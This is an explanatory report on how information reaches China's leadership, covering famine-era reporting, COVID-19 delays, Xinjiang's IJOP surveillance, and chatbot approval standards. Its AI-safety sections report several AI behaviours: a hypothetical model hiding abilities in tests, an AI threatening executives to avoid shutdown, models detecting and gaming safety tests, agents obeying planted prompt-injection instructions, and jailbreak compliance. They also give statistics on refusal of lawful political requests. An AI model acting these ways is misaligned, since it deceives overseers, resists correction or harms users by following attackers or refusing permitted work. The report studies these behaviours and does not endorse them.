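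According to *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025), fear also played a part. He and Wu used records from about 1,400 counties on a purge that punished critics of Party policy in 1957 and 1958. Where the purge had claimed more victims, the surviving officials were more likely to exaggerate harvests and took more grain from farmers. They estimate that a county with 226 victims would have had about 28 deaths per thousand people in a famine year, compared with 26 in a county with 55 victims.

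That finding is relevant to Xi, whose discipline authorities punish hundreds of thousands of people a year, but the comparison is loose. Mao's purge punished people for disagreeing about policy, especially grain policy, while Xi's campaigns mostly bring charges of corruption. Xi also has market prices and plenty of other independent figures to check provincial reports against, which Mao's central government lacked.

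### Growth figures and trial projects

Satellites provide one such check. The economist Luis Martínez compared official growth figures for 184 countries with changes in their night-time lights, which governments can hardly fake. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* reports that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so a true rate of 2% is reported as 2.7%. Governments exaggerate more where they have more reason to or face fewer constraints. But the study covers only 1992 to 2013 and compares autocracies with democracies, so it can't show what changed under Xi.

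Luo, Wang and Yang (2025) come closer to measuring that change. They traced about 116,000 policies through 3.7 million Chinese government documents from 2004 to 2020. *The Consequences of Policy Centralization in China*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that before 2013, officials who introduced local policies had about an 8% better chance of promotion. That advantage then disappeared, and officials who carried out central directives quickly and fully gained a similar one. Local governments also became twice as likely to copy central policies exactly. Some provinces with little wind built wind farms because Beijing wanted them. An official who is promoted for compliance has little reason to tell Beijing that its policy is a mistake.

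Researchers disagree about whether local officials now experiment less with policy. Teets and Hasmath (2020) found a notable reduction in experiments under Xi. Heffer and Schubert (2023), in *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China*, examined more than 3,000 regulations from ten cities between 2010 and 2019 and found that the share involving experiments had generally risen. They think officials now experiment because Xi has ordered it and superiors punish inaction. Even if Heffer and Schubert are right, these experiments may not produce honest results, because officials under threat of punishment will want to report success.

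Misleading policy trials also predate Xi's rule. Wang and Yang (2025), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, studied trials going back to 1980. Most took place in unusually favourable locations, and local politicians put in extra effort that nobody could repeat nationwide. The central government did not fully allow for either factor when it judged the results. Trials of AI could mislead Beijing in the same way. A city that tests an AI system in its best hospitals, with its leaders watching, will probably see fewer accidents than an ordinary city would.

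### The first weeks of COVID-19

After SARS, China built a computer system that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to Beijing. When doctors in Wuhan began to see an unexplained pneumonia in December 2019, the system gave no timely warning because hospitals deferred to local health officials. National disease-control officials learned of the outbreak from local notices that leaked onto the internet. The following table separates what happened in Wuhan from what the central government knew and did.

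| Date | Wuhan | Central government |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 December 2019 | Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, warns former classmates in a private chat. The city announces 27 cases. | Learns of the outbreak and sends experts to the city |
| 3 January 2020 | Police reprimand Li for spreading rumours | The National Health Commission forbids laboratories to publish findings about the virus without permission |
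| 7 January | The city is holding its annual political meetings and reports no new cases | Xi gives instructions on the outbreak to the Standing Committee, by his own later account |
| 14 January | The city still reports no new cases | The head of the health commission privately warns provincial officials of the most severe challenge since SARS |
| 18 January | A neighbourhood holds a banquet for about 40,000 families | Has still not warned the public |
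| 20 January | | Xi makes his first public statement, and a government expert confirms that the virus spreads between people |
| 23 January | The lockdown begins | |

Local officials in Wuhan hid the early spread of COVID-19 and silenced doctors. But Xi knew about the outbreak by 7 January 2020, and on 14 January his health officials privately warned that it was very serious, according to internal documents that the Associated Press revealed that April. The central government was therefore responsible for the six days of public silence that followed. It may still have underestimated the danger, because Wuhan's false case counts made the outbreak look contained.

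Centralisation may have added to the delay. Wuhan's mayor told state television in late January that a local government could release such information only with authorisation. The mayor had a motive to shift blame, but the health commission's order to laboratories shows that Beijing also restricted information.

The Aquila Report's *How the Coronavirus Revealed Authoritarianism's Fatal Flaw*, an essay from early 2020, presents the crisis as a failure of authoritarian rule. A comparison with SARS makes it hard to blame Xi's consolidation of power in particular. The SARS cover-up lasted about four months under a more collective leadership, whereas in 2020 the government confirmed the main danger three weeks after the first leak. Better laboratories and post-SARS reforms explain some of the improvement. Once Xi acted, the response was enormous, with more than 50 million people under lockdown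 by February.

### Who would report a dangerous AI model

Suppose engineers at a Chinese company discover, before releasing a model, that it hides its abilities during safety tests. Nobody outside the company knows, and its managers have the usual reasons to keep quiet.

Under rules in force since November 2025, companies in China must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China within four hours, or within one hour if the incident affects critical infrastructure such as power or banking. The provincial office then has an hour to inform Beijing of the most serious incidents. The rules impose heavier penalties for concealment and allow leniency for companies that took reasonable precautions and reported on time. China's 2023 rule on generative AI also requires companies to report illegal content that their public services produce.

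These rules deal sensibly with an official's temptation to delay reporting, but they mainly cover harm that has already happened, such as a large data leak, a long breakdown or a heavy financial loss. An alarming test result from an unreleased model would not clearly count as an incident, and the 2023 rule exempts research and internal tools. Engineers might therefore have no clear duty to report the most important warning they find.

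An engineer could also bypass the managers and go to the authorities. China's Cybersecurity Law lets anyone report threats to network security and requires the authorities to keep the person's identity confidential. This offers little protection to someone whose employer has powerful allies in government, because that person has few other sources of help. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) describes how the government has crushed independent organisations, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists since 2012. Li's reprimand for a private message to colleagues also gives a cautious engineer a reason to say nothing.

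AI is in some ways easier to monitor than an epidemic or a harvest. Only a few Chinese companies build frontier models, whereas thousands of communes reported grain. A central regulator could put its own testers in those companies, or require them to send test results directly to Beijing. Xi's government did something similar with air pollution when it replaced readings that cities could falsify with automatic monitors that send data directly to the central government. Reported pollution then rose sharply. Centralisation can therefore bring bad news to the leadership if it wants that news and knows what to measure, but deception by an AI model is much harder to measure than air pollution.

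### What Chinese experts can say in public

Chinese scientists discuss catastrophic risks from AI more freely than the censorship of other subjects might suggest. Fu reports that Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, has spoken publicly of "existential risks" from large language models. Zeng Yi, who directs an AI ethics centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has warned that AGI could surpass human intelligence. Even the CAC's chief engineer, Sun Weimin, has called large models overhyped.

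People can complain about AI scams and jobs lost to AI, especially if they present their concerns as a matter of responsible governance. Criticizing how the state uses AI is much more dangerous. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, objected to facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019 and later to a national digital identity system. Wang recounts how the authorities deleted Lao's posts and suspended her social media account, while state media attacked her. Censors have also removed articles about whether China is becoming an "AI island" cut off from the rest of the world.

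Chinese scientists can speak freely about catastrophic AI risk in general, partly because Xi has raised the subject himself. They have not yet had to tell him that a particular Chinese model should be stopped, and they could lose that freedom if a warning concerned a project he had personally promoted. In 1956 Zhou Enlai could still argue with Mao about the pace of growth, but by 1958 the same argument counted as disloyalty.

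Some of them do have access to the leadership. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* describes a long Chinese tradition of letting intellectuals shape policy through internal channels, and Gao Wen and Zheng Nanning have both lectured the Politburo on AI. Xue Lan, also of Tsinghua, has headed a national expert committee on AI governance. Xi wrote a letter praising Yao's work in 2024, although it was about teaching and research. General warnings about AI have therefore very probably reached Xi, and the change in his speeches since 2018 suggests he has taken in some of them.

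Warnings can also come from abroad. To illustrate the danger, Yao described an AI model that sent threatening emails to company executives to avoid being shut down. The example matches a test result that the American company Anthropic had published a few weeks earlier. If American companies keep publishing such results, Chinese leaders can learn about many dangers even when their own companies don't disclose them. They would still not know which Chinese models behave the same way.

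### Whether AI helps rulers see

AI might solve the information problem by letting a ruler bypass officials. Harari argued in 2018 that the urge to gather all information in one place was the main handicap of twentieth-century dictatorships, and that AI could turn it into an advantage. A government could collect data on everyone and use AI to find patterns in it.

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues the opposite. A machine-learning system finds patterns in whatever data it receives, so if officials falsify their figures and citizens hide their opinions, it learns from the falsehoods. The government then acts on the system's output, people adapt their behaviour again, and the next round of data seems to confirm the mistake. Critics in a democracy can point out such errors, but Farrell and colleagues warn that in an autocracy AI may create a false appearance of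 consensus and hide divisions in society until it is too late.

They offered this as a plausible argument but did not test it. Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student in California, tested part of it, as Farrell reported in 2023. Yang took 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and scored them with a model a Chinese company used to detect politically sensitive content. The model was less accurate where there had been more censorship, according to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). People who expect punishment avoid sensitive subjects, which leaves the model too few examples to learn from. The Carnegie Endowment made the same point in March 2026 and added that users keep inventing puns and coded phrases to evade detection.

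Giving the system more censored posts hardly helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved it considerably. Farrell concludes that authoritarian governments depend on information from freer societies. That information may be easy to get, however. Gao Wen has said that Chinese data make up only 1.3% of the world's large-model datasets, so models trained on those datasets have already learned from a great deal of uncensored text.

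The Ideas Letter notes that surveillance records of movements, purchases and social contacts can also reveal preferences that people never express. A government with that data may notice local anger sooner than Mao's could. But *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues that AI "bureaucratizes uncertainty" instead of removing it, because officials still have to decide how much suspicion justifies action.

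Both sides of this dispute focus mainly on what rulers know about the public. A dangerous result inside an AI laboratory is different because only a few people know about it, and they may never write it down. AI tools could search a company's test records for signs of trouble if the government required complete records and gave inspectors access to them. Officials would still have to report the findings to Xi, who might not want to hear them.

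## How AI surveillance has been used in repression

In Xinjiang, in China's far northwest, the authorities have come closer to collecting data on everyone than anywhere else in the country. About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live there. From late 2016 the authorities sent up to a million of them to "political education" camps, according to estimates that Human Rights Watch calls credible in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). To decide whom to investigate, officials use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police data system that gathers information about residents and flags those it classes as suspicious.

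A committee can repress as harshly as a single ruler, so the scale of the repression matters less here than who wanted the surveillance systems, who paid for them and whether anyone tested them before they were widely used.

### From a phone call to a camp

Officials in Xinjiang communicate with the IJOP through a mobile app. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy in early 2018 and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, take its code apart. The researchers could not log in or reach the central system, so they learned what the app told officials to do but not how often each rule applied. Their findings, together with procurement documents and interviews with former residents, point to five steps:

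1. **Collection.** Cameras, checkpoints and devices that detect nearby phones send data to the system. It also draws on electricity use, parcel deliveries and visits to petrol stations, where drivers must swipe their identity cards. Officials who visit people at home type in more, down to height and blood type.
2. **Comparison.** The system checks the data against its rules. Many seem to be simple conditions, such as "if the driver is not the car's registered owner, investigate".
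3. **Alert.** The system sends an official an "investigative mission" about a person, a vehicle or an event.
4. **Visit.** The official questions the person or the family, sometimes searches their phones, picks an explanation from a menu and records whether the police should look further.
5. **Decision.** Police and other officials decide what happens next, which may be detention in a camp. Human Rights Watch found no sign that prosecutors or courts took part, although China's constitution requires one or the other to approve an arrest.

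Officers at a checkpoint could skip most of these steps. When someone on a watch list passed through, the app could display an instruction to collect information, hold the person for interrogation or arrest them immediately.

Many of the triggers were ordinary events in people's lives.

| Trigger | What the official had to find out |
|---|---|
| A household uses an unusual amount of electricity | Whether new appliances, building work, farming or power tools explain it |
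| The system loses track of a phone, vehicle or identity card | Why it disappeared, and whether the person seems suspicious |
| Someone buys petrol for a car registered to another person | Whether the driver borrowed, rented or bought the car |
| Someone stays abroad "too long" | The reason for the trip, the person's foreign contacts and what is on the phone |
| A relative gets a new phone number | Why the relative wanted it |

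The app also listed 36 types of people for special attention, including those who seldom used their front door, had given up their smartphones, had too many children or had collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm". Officials had to record the use of 51 "suspicious" internet tools, among them WhatsApp and Skype. One woman told Human Rights Watch that police found WhatsApp on her husband's new phone and asked for a receipt to prove that it had come with the phone. She sent one, but the authorities took him to a camp shortly afterwards.

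Most of the IJOP's triggers did not mention religion or ethnicity, and the system seems to have collected data on everyone in Xinjiang. Much of the discrimination therefore probably came from how officials used it. At some checkpoints, guards reportedly searched Uyghurs while letting other travellers through a "green channel". But suppliers also built discrimination into the technology. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) describes software for recognising Uyghur faces in the cameras that feed the IJOP.

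This system used machine learning for much of its surveillance but apparently little for deciding whom to flag. Machine learning helped cameras recognise faces and number plates, while the known rules for flagging people were simple enough for any clerk to write down. The central system remains largely hidden, so it may use more advanced analysis than the app revealed. Still, Sania and colleagues also conclude that simple rules, rather than a trained model's predictions, determined who was detained.

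### The Aksu list

A leaked spreadsheet from Aksu, a prefecture in western Xinjiang, gives the official reasons for individual detentions. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analyses its entries on more than 2,000 people flagged by the IJOP, all apparently Uyghurs and about half of them women. Officials sent them to camps between mid-2016 and late 2018, including more than 100 on the peak day. Uyghurs living abroad recognised 18 of the names as close relatives, and two specialists on Xinjiang judged the document authentic.

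One entry concerns a woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms T. The system flagged her for "links to sensitive countries" because she received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. It recorded the length of each call to the second. Human Rights Watch called the number and reached Ms T's sister.

Officials detained other people for travelling without telling the authorities, for repeatedly switching off a phone or for being "generally untrustworthy". Some entries gave being "born after the 1980s" as a reason. One man had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s and let his wife wear a veil in the early 2000s.

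For about 10% of the people on the list, the stated reason was terrorism or extremism. None of their entries included an allegation that they had committed, planned or encouraged violence. About one in five of them had downloaded or shared forbidden material. The rest were related to someone who had, or to someone already detained on such grounds.

The list covers only detainees, so it cannot show how many people officials left alone after the IJOP flagged them. It is also one document from one area, but a similar leaked list from Karakax county also mentions the IJOP repeatedly and gives officials' opinions on whether to keep people in detention. The two lists together contain records on several thousand people, according to Amnesty International's *Leaked Chinese government documents*.

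An official who worked with the IJOP told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that detentions at first targeted people who spread terrorist videos, funded a banned group or took part in riots. The official said that after every locality received a quota for arrests, officials began to pick up drunkards, people who argued with their neighbours and people they thought lazy, and accused them all of extremism.

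The same official said colleagues later learned to clear alerts without properly investigating them, because there were too many to check. If the system had lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had been working in the fields, wait for him to say yes, and enter that as the result of their investigation. The app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks and logged their locations, but their superiors could still end up with a database of made-up, reassuring answers, a small version of the information problem that AI was supposed to solve.

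### The government's account and the UN's assessment

The Chinese government presents its policy in Xinjiang as a response to terrorism. Attacks had taken place, including the May 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi, the regional capital, which killed dozens of people. The government said in March 2019 that it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. It calls the camps vocational education and training centres, and says they offer leniency and rehabilitation to people whose offences are minor, while courts punish serious crimes. It also says it respects religious freedom and that its technology identifies criminals "with precision".

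By contrast, the UN human rights office concluded that the arbitrary and discriminatory detentions may amount to crimes against humanity, as CSW's *UN alleges China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang* (2022) reports. Its assessment, published on 31 August 2022, drew on official documents and interviews with 26 former detainees. It also found patterns of torture or other ill-treatment in the centres between 2017 and 2019.

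The UN office traced part of the problem to the law. China's definition of terrorism covers "propositions" as well as actions, and regional rules count an "irregular" beard or a refusal to watch television as expressions of extremism. By December 2014, local authorities were handing out a list of 75 signs of religious extremism, which included suddenly giving up alcohol and tobacco. Officials had thus decided that ordinary religious behaviour was dangerous well before police began using the app that Human Rights Watch examined. Better software would have found more people who met those definitions without correcting the definitions themselves.

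Attacks on civilians give any government a reason to improve its policing, but they do not explain why officials detained people for a sister's phone calls. The Aksu list is also hard to reconcile with the claim of precision.

### Facial recognition and protest

Most police surveillance in China takes place outside Xinjiang, and *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) offers the best quantitative evidence about it. The paper examines whether local unrest leads police to buy facial recognition, whether the purchases reduce later unrest and whether they help the suppliers develop new products.

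They took 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports. These included protests, demands on the authorities and threats, such as of a boycott. They then searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial recognition. More than 28,000 of these purchases were for policing and public security. In one, a city police force in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

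Police bought more of the technology in the three months after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies, purchases then rose by about 0.20 standard deviations. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that police were mostly reacting to it.

A fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for cameras, so Beraja and colleagues also used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest. On days when people were protesting elsewhere in China, weather such as thunder affected whether people protested locally too. Apart from its effect on protests, thunder gives the police no obvious reason to buy facial recognition. The estimated effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, when the researchers used only the differences in unrest that the weather could explain.

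Weather that usually encourages unrest led to less of it where the police had already bought more AI. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference. Police forces that bought more facial recognition also later hired fewer new officers and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. These findings are good evidence that the systems made protest rarer, but they do not show whether police arrested the organisers or people became afraid to join in, or whether people had fewer grievances.

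Suppliers also benefited. Two years after its first police contract in a place with above-average unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than otherwise expected, an increase of 48.6%. The increase included commercial products, and such companies became about three times as likely to start exporting. One likely reason is that police contracts gave them access to large amounts of government data.

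Local police and technology companies therefore have their own reasons to expand surveillance, whoever leads the Party. These results apply less clearly to the companies that build frontier models. Images from street cameras are much more useful for recognising faces than for training a chatbot, and a count of new software products does not measure major technical advances. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that Chinese AI innovation comes mainly from repression.

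### Surveillance in place of public spending

Surveillance may also change how a government treats people who never protest. In the 2021 article *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, the political scientist Xu Xu argues that a ruler who cannot tell opponents from loyal citizens has to keep everyone reasonably content, for example by paying for schools and clinics. Once surveillance identifies the most determined opponents, the ruler can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

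Xu tested this by comparing Chinese counties that adopted digital surveillance at different times. After adopting it, local governments spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. Frantz and colleagues similarly found that dictators rely more on force as they gather power. In Xu's theory, however, better information is enough to produce the shift, so a collective leadership with the same technology would have the same incentive.

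### Language models and opinion monitoring

Police have long searched the internet for forbidden words. They can also use language models to summarise or translate discussions and to flag posts that criticise the government without using forbidden words. That could make it much cheaper to monitor what people write.

Some of the most direct evidence of Chinese interest in AI surveillance comes from OpenAI, an American company. In February 2025 it reported banning a group of accounts whose users wanted help with the code and sales pitches for a monitoring tool. The users said the tool collected posts about protests in Western countries for the Chinese security services. In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning more accounts, which seemed to have links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked for help with a proposal to compare travel bookings with police records and warn of journeys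 by Uyghurs and others considered high-risk.

These cases are better evidence of demand for AI surveillance than of its use, since a proposal may never lead to a working system. They also look more like the work of contractors and lower-level officials than the result of an order from Xi, because a national security service with a mature system would have little reason to ask an American chatbot for help with the plans.

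Older systems also remain important. Sania and colleagues compared six systems in six countries and list the IJOP among those whose use is still expanding. They argue that AI can serve repression without being especially capable, because much of the harm comes from linking databases and removing oversight.

### Who drove deployment

China's surveillance state is older than Xi's rule. Human Rights Watch traces its digital form to about 2000, when the Ministry of Public Security began the Golden Shield Project to connect police databases across the country. In 2003 the ministry adopted "intelligence-led policing", a model British police developed in the 1990s. In 2004 Beijing began testing a system that divides neighbourhoods into small grids for closer supervision. Surveillance grew around the 2008 Olympics, and after protests in Tibet that year and deadly riots in Urumqi in 2009. All this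 happened under Jiang and Hu, so a collective leadership was willing to build the foundations of the surveillance state.

Xi himself demanded much greater severity in Xinjiang. In internal speeches from 2014, which The New York Times obtained, he told officials to use the tools of "dictatorship" against extremism and separatism and to show "absolutely no mercy". He did not order mass detention in these speeches, and others decided how to carry out his instructions.

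One of those people was Chen Quanguo, who became Xinjiang's Party secretary in 2016 after running Tibet. He brought with him a system of closely spaced street-corner police stations, and in August 2017 he ordered round-the-clock surveillance with "no blind spots". The regional police managed the IJOP. Regional authorities were also unusually important buyers. The regional government issued almost 40% of Xinjiang's police contracts for facial recognition, according to Beraja and colleagues, whose main analysis covers purchases by the prefectures below it.

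The supplier, China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, is a state-owned military contractor. It announced in March 2016, before Chen arrived, that it had won a contract for a system to predict terrorism from people's everyday behaviour. In 2017 it opened a laboratory with the police in Urumqi to study further uses of such data. It had a commercial reason to promise accuracy, but as a state company it was also carrying out government policy.

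Elsewhere in China, local police made most of the surveillance purchases that Beraja and colleagues studied. Many of the contracts belonged to national programmes such as Skynet, which covers cities with cameras, and local officials have to answer to their superiors for unrest, so the police were not acting independently. But surveillance could spread without anyone in Beijing approving each purchase. All the contracts date from Xi's time in office, so they cannot show whether police would have bought less under Hu.

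Xi's personal power seems to explain the severity of the repression in Xinjiang better than it explains the use of surveillance technology there. Hu Jintao's government responded to the 2009 riots with more police and cameras, but did not put hundreds of thousands of people in camps. The comparison is imperfect, because by 2016 the technology was cheaper and there had been further attacks. Still, once Xi had called for no mercy, officials who doubted the campaign had no rival leader to turn to. The authorities also detained officials they considered disloyal, so refusing to take part was dangerous.

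### What testing came first

According to Sania and colleagues, the IJOP began with a pilot, but the authorities have never published the results. It is therefore unknown whether they measured how often the system flagged harmless people, or whether they would have considered a high rate a fault. In official documents, the authorities told officers to take everyone who "ought to be taken". If they ran the pilot on that principle, they could have counted a long list of suspects as a success.

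Less is known about testing by police elsewhere. They bought most heavily within three months of unrest, which left little time for a careful local trial. However, many may have chosen products that other forces already used.

Secrecy about testing also occurs outside China. Sania and colleagues found little information about how developers had evaluated an American network of number-plate cameras or an Israeli system for identifying military targets. By contrast, outside experts helped to evaluate British police vans with facial recognition and Amsterdam's system for detecting welfare fraud. Amsterdam abandoned its system because it wrongly flagged foreigners more often than Dutch citizens and did worse than the method it was meant to replace.

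In Xinjiang, residents could not demand such an evaluation, and the UN human rights office knew of no official punished for abuses in the camps. Human Rights Watch found that officials instead extended the IJOP to vet applicants for police jobs, screen people for anti-poverty programmes and choose workers for transfer to factories. By January 2020, the system's builder had a contract worth nearly $43 million for another IJOP in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, a region that also has a large Muslim population.

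## Political control of chatbots and its effect on safety

Chatbots in China get much closer testing than the IJOP is known to have had. Before offering a chatbot to the public, a company must test the model on at least a thousand questions, and officials then run their own tests. Much of this testing aims to keep chatbots within the Party's political limits. It could also make AI safer if companies and officials used the same procedures to look for other dangers, or less safe if it diverted effort from other safety work or damaged the models.

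### How a chatbot gets approved

The legal basis for political control of chatbots is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Regulators softened the measures before they took effect. The measures require public AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prohibit content that incites subversion, encourages separatism or harms the nation's image. They also cover discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. If a service could influence public opinion or help people mobilise, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the government. Officials can demand details of the training data and suspend a service whose provider refuses to correct violations.

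The measures do not explain how to test a model. Those instructions are in the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped to draft it, as did several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Bit Wise, in *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*, a guide to the 2024 draft published by ChinaTalk, notes that such a standard is formally only a recommendation but may become binding in practice. The approval process has roughly six steps:

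1. The company samples each source of training data, such as a website, and rejects the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy". It repeats the check after collecting the data.
2. It filters all the data and samples what remains.
3. It compiles at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, 2,000 general test questions, 500 questions the model should refuse and 500 it should answer. It must update the keywords every week and the questions every month.
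4. It tests the model on samples of these questions.
5. It applies for approval and submits its keywords, its test questions and its rules for the workers who label data. Officials also get access to the model and test it themselves.
6. After launch, its staff monitor what users type and what the model produces. The company must test the model again after any important update.

The standard sets these pass marks:

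| What the company checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions checked by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% free of all listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
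| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The requirement in the last row stops companies from passing with a model that refuses to discuss China at all. The questions the model should answer must include some on the country's political system, history and "heroic martyrs".

Provincial regulators often expect more than the standard requires. Bit Wise cites advice from NetEase, which sells compliance services, to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 general questions and show a refusal rate of at least 97%. But companies themselves run the standard's tests, and some may be able to hide unsuitable training data from the regulator.

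### How much of the test is about politics

The standard lists 31 risks in five categories and sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk. Multiplying the number of risks in each category by the minimum number of questions per risk gives a rough idea of the standard's priorities.

| Category | Risks | Minimum number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 400 |
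| Discrimination | 9 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as copying protected work | 5 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the company decides how to distribute the other 870. The minimums require slightly more questions about discrimination than about politics. The "socialist core values" category is only partly political. Three of its eight risks clearly concern the Party's hold on power: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism or social instability. The others include terrorism, pornography and ethnic hatred, which companies in many countries try to keep out of their chatbots.

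Other parts of the standard give more weight to politics. The keyword list must have at least 200 entries for each "socialist core values" risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination, with no minimum for other risks. The questions a model should refuse also don't have to cover any category beyond those two.

The 31 risks do not explicitly include biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A regulator could object to instructions for making a nerve agent under a broader heading, such as content that endangers national security or people's health. But a company can meet every minimum in the standard without asking its model any questions about weapons. The standard does require companies to check for security flaws in their software and for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves. These checks mainly protect the AI system from attackers rather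 than prevent the system from harming people.

An earlier version did mention catastrophic risks. Bit Wise reports that TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, told developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons. It gave no further details or tests. The May 2024 draft of the national standard omitted the passage, as did the final version. The safety benchmark for large models that China began to develop in 2026 could fill this gap if regulators made it a condition of approval.

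### What Chinese models refuse

Political limits show up in the models' behaviour. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked four Chinese and four American models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the place names and the word for the government between versions. In English, the Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the request named Chinese cities.

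The American models also refused 22.9% of requests about China but none about the foreign democracy, so some of the extra caution about China has causes other than Chinese censorship. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) similarly found that Chinese topics, such as the one-child policy, were among those OpenAI's moderation tool flagged most.

The Chinese models' refusals resemble China's internet censorship, which tolerates some criticism but tries to stop people from organising. The models refused 59.7% of requests for help mobilising people, compared with 32.6% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They even refused 53.7% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government. But they also refused about 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone, although three of the four models could correctly label about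 95% of such criticism as harmless to public order in this sense. Companies probably make their models refuse so broadly because an unnecessary refusal is less risky for them than a forbidden answer.

Refusals are an incomplete measure of censorship. In Chinese, the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and those about a foreign country shrank from 62 percentage points to about 20, partly because the models more often gave evasive answers instead of refusing. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese but 7% in English. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that DeepSeek and Qwen refused questions about political figures most often in Arabic, but some apparent refusals occurred only because a model did not recognise the person.

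Liu and colleagues also tested whether Chinese models are especially strict about politics rather than about harmful subjects in general. They matched 58 harmful political requests with 58 non-political ones of similar severity. The difference between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18.4 points larger for the political requests, but chance could easily explain this (p = 0.243), and the difference disappeared when they left out two of the American models. This comparison does not show that Chinese companies guard against political trouble at the expense of everything else.

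### Using the approval process for other dangers

The approval process helps with safety because it lets the Chinese government test a chatbot and keep it off the market. Companies already employ people to write test questions, filter data and monitor users. Regulators could add biological weapons to the standard's list of risks and require 50 more test questions about them. Companies could also use their existing filters to remove instructions for making pathogens from training data. Xi has the authority to order such changes, but the standard still omitted weapons in 2025.

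Added questions could reveal whether a chatbot will explain how to make a poison, but not whether an AI agent left to work on a computer for hours would break into other systems or resist being shut down. Officials who are good at judging political answers may also lack the skills to test for such behavior.

Test results may also become less reliable, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. A model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test could pass any assessment officials set. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never detecting tests to detecting them nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for instance, described a test scenario in its reasoning as probably fictional.

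The approval process also does not cover models that a company uses only internally. When officials approve a chatbot, they judge it together with the company's monitoring and filters, which are not included when someone downloads an open-weight model.

### Resistance to misuse

Companies that spend time on political testing may have less time to test for other risks, but outsiders cannot easily measure how they divide their effort. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found results for 31 models, or 3.6%, and only nine had results published by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). This is good evidence that the companies are secretive but weaker evidence that they neglect safety,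 because they may have tested other models privately.

Tests of the models themselves are more informative. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The testers worded clearly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of these requests, while the American models complied with 8%.

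The same evaluation is the source of Remler's figure that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions. In a simulation, attackers planted instructions that diverted the agents from their tasks, and the agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords.

The American government has an interest in making Chinese models look bad, and its commerce secretary used the results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". That interest might influence which tests it chooses or publicises, but can hardly explain a gap as wide as 94% to 8%. Open release probably does not fully explain the gap either, because the American models tested included an open-weight one, gpt-oss. NIST published its findings without a response from DeepSeek.

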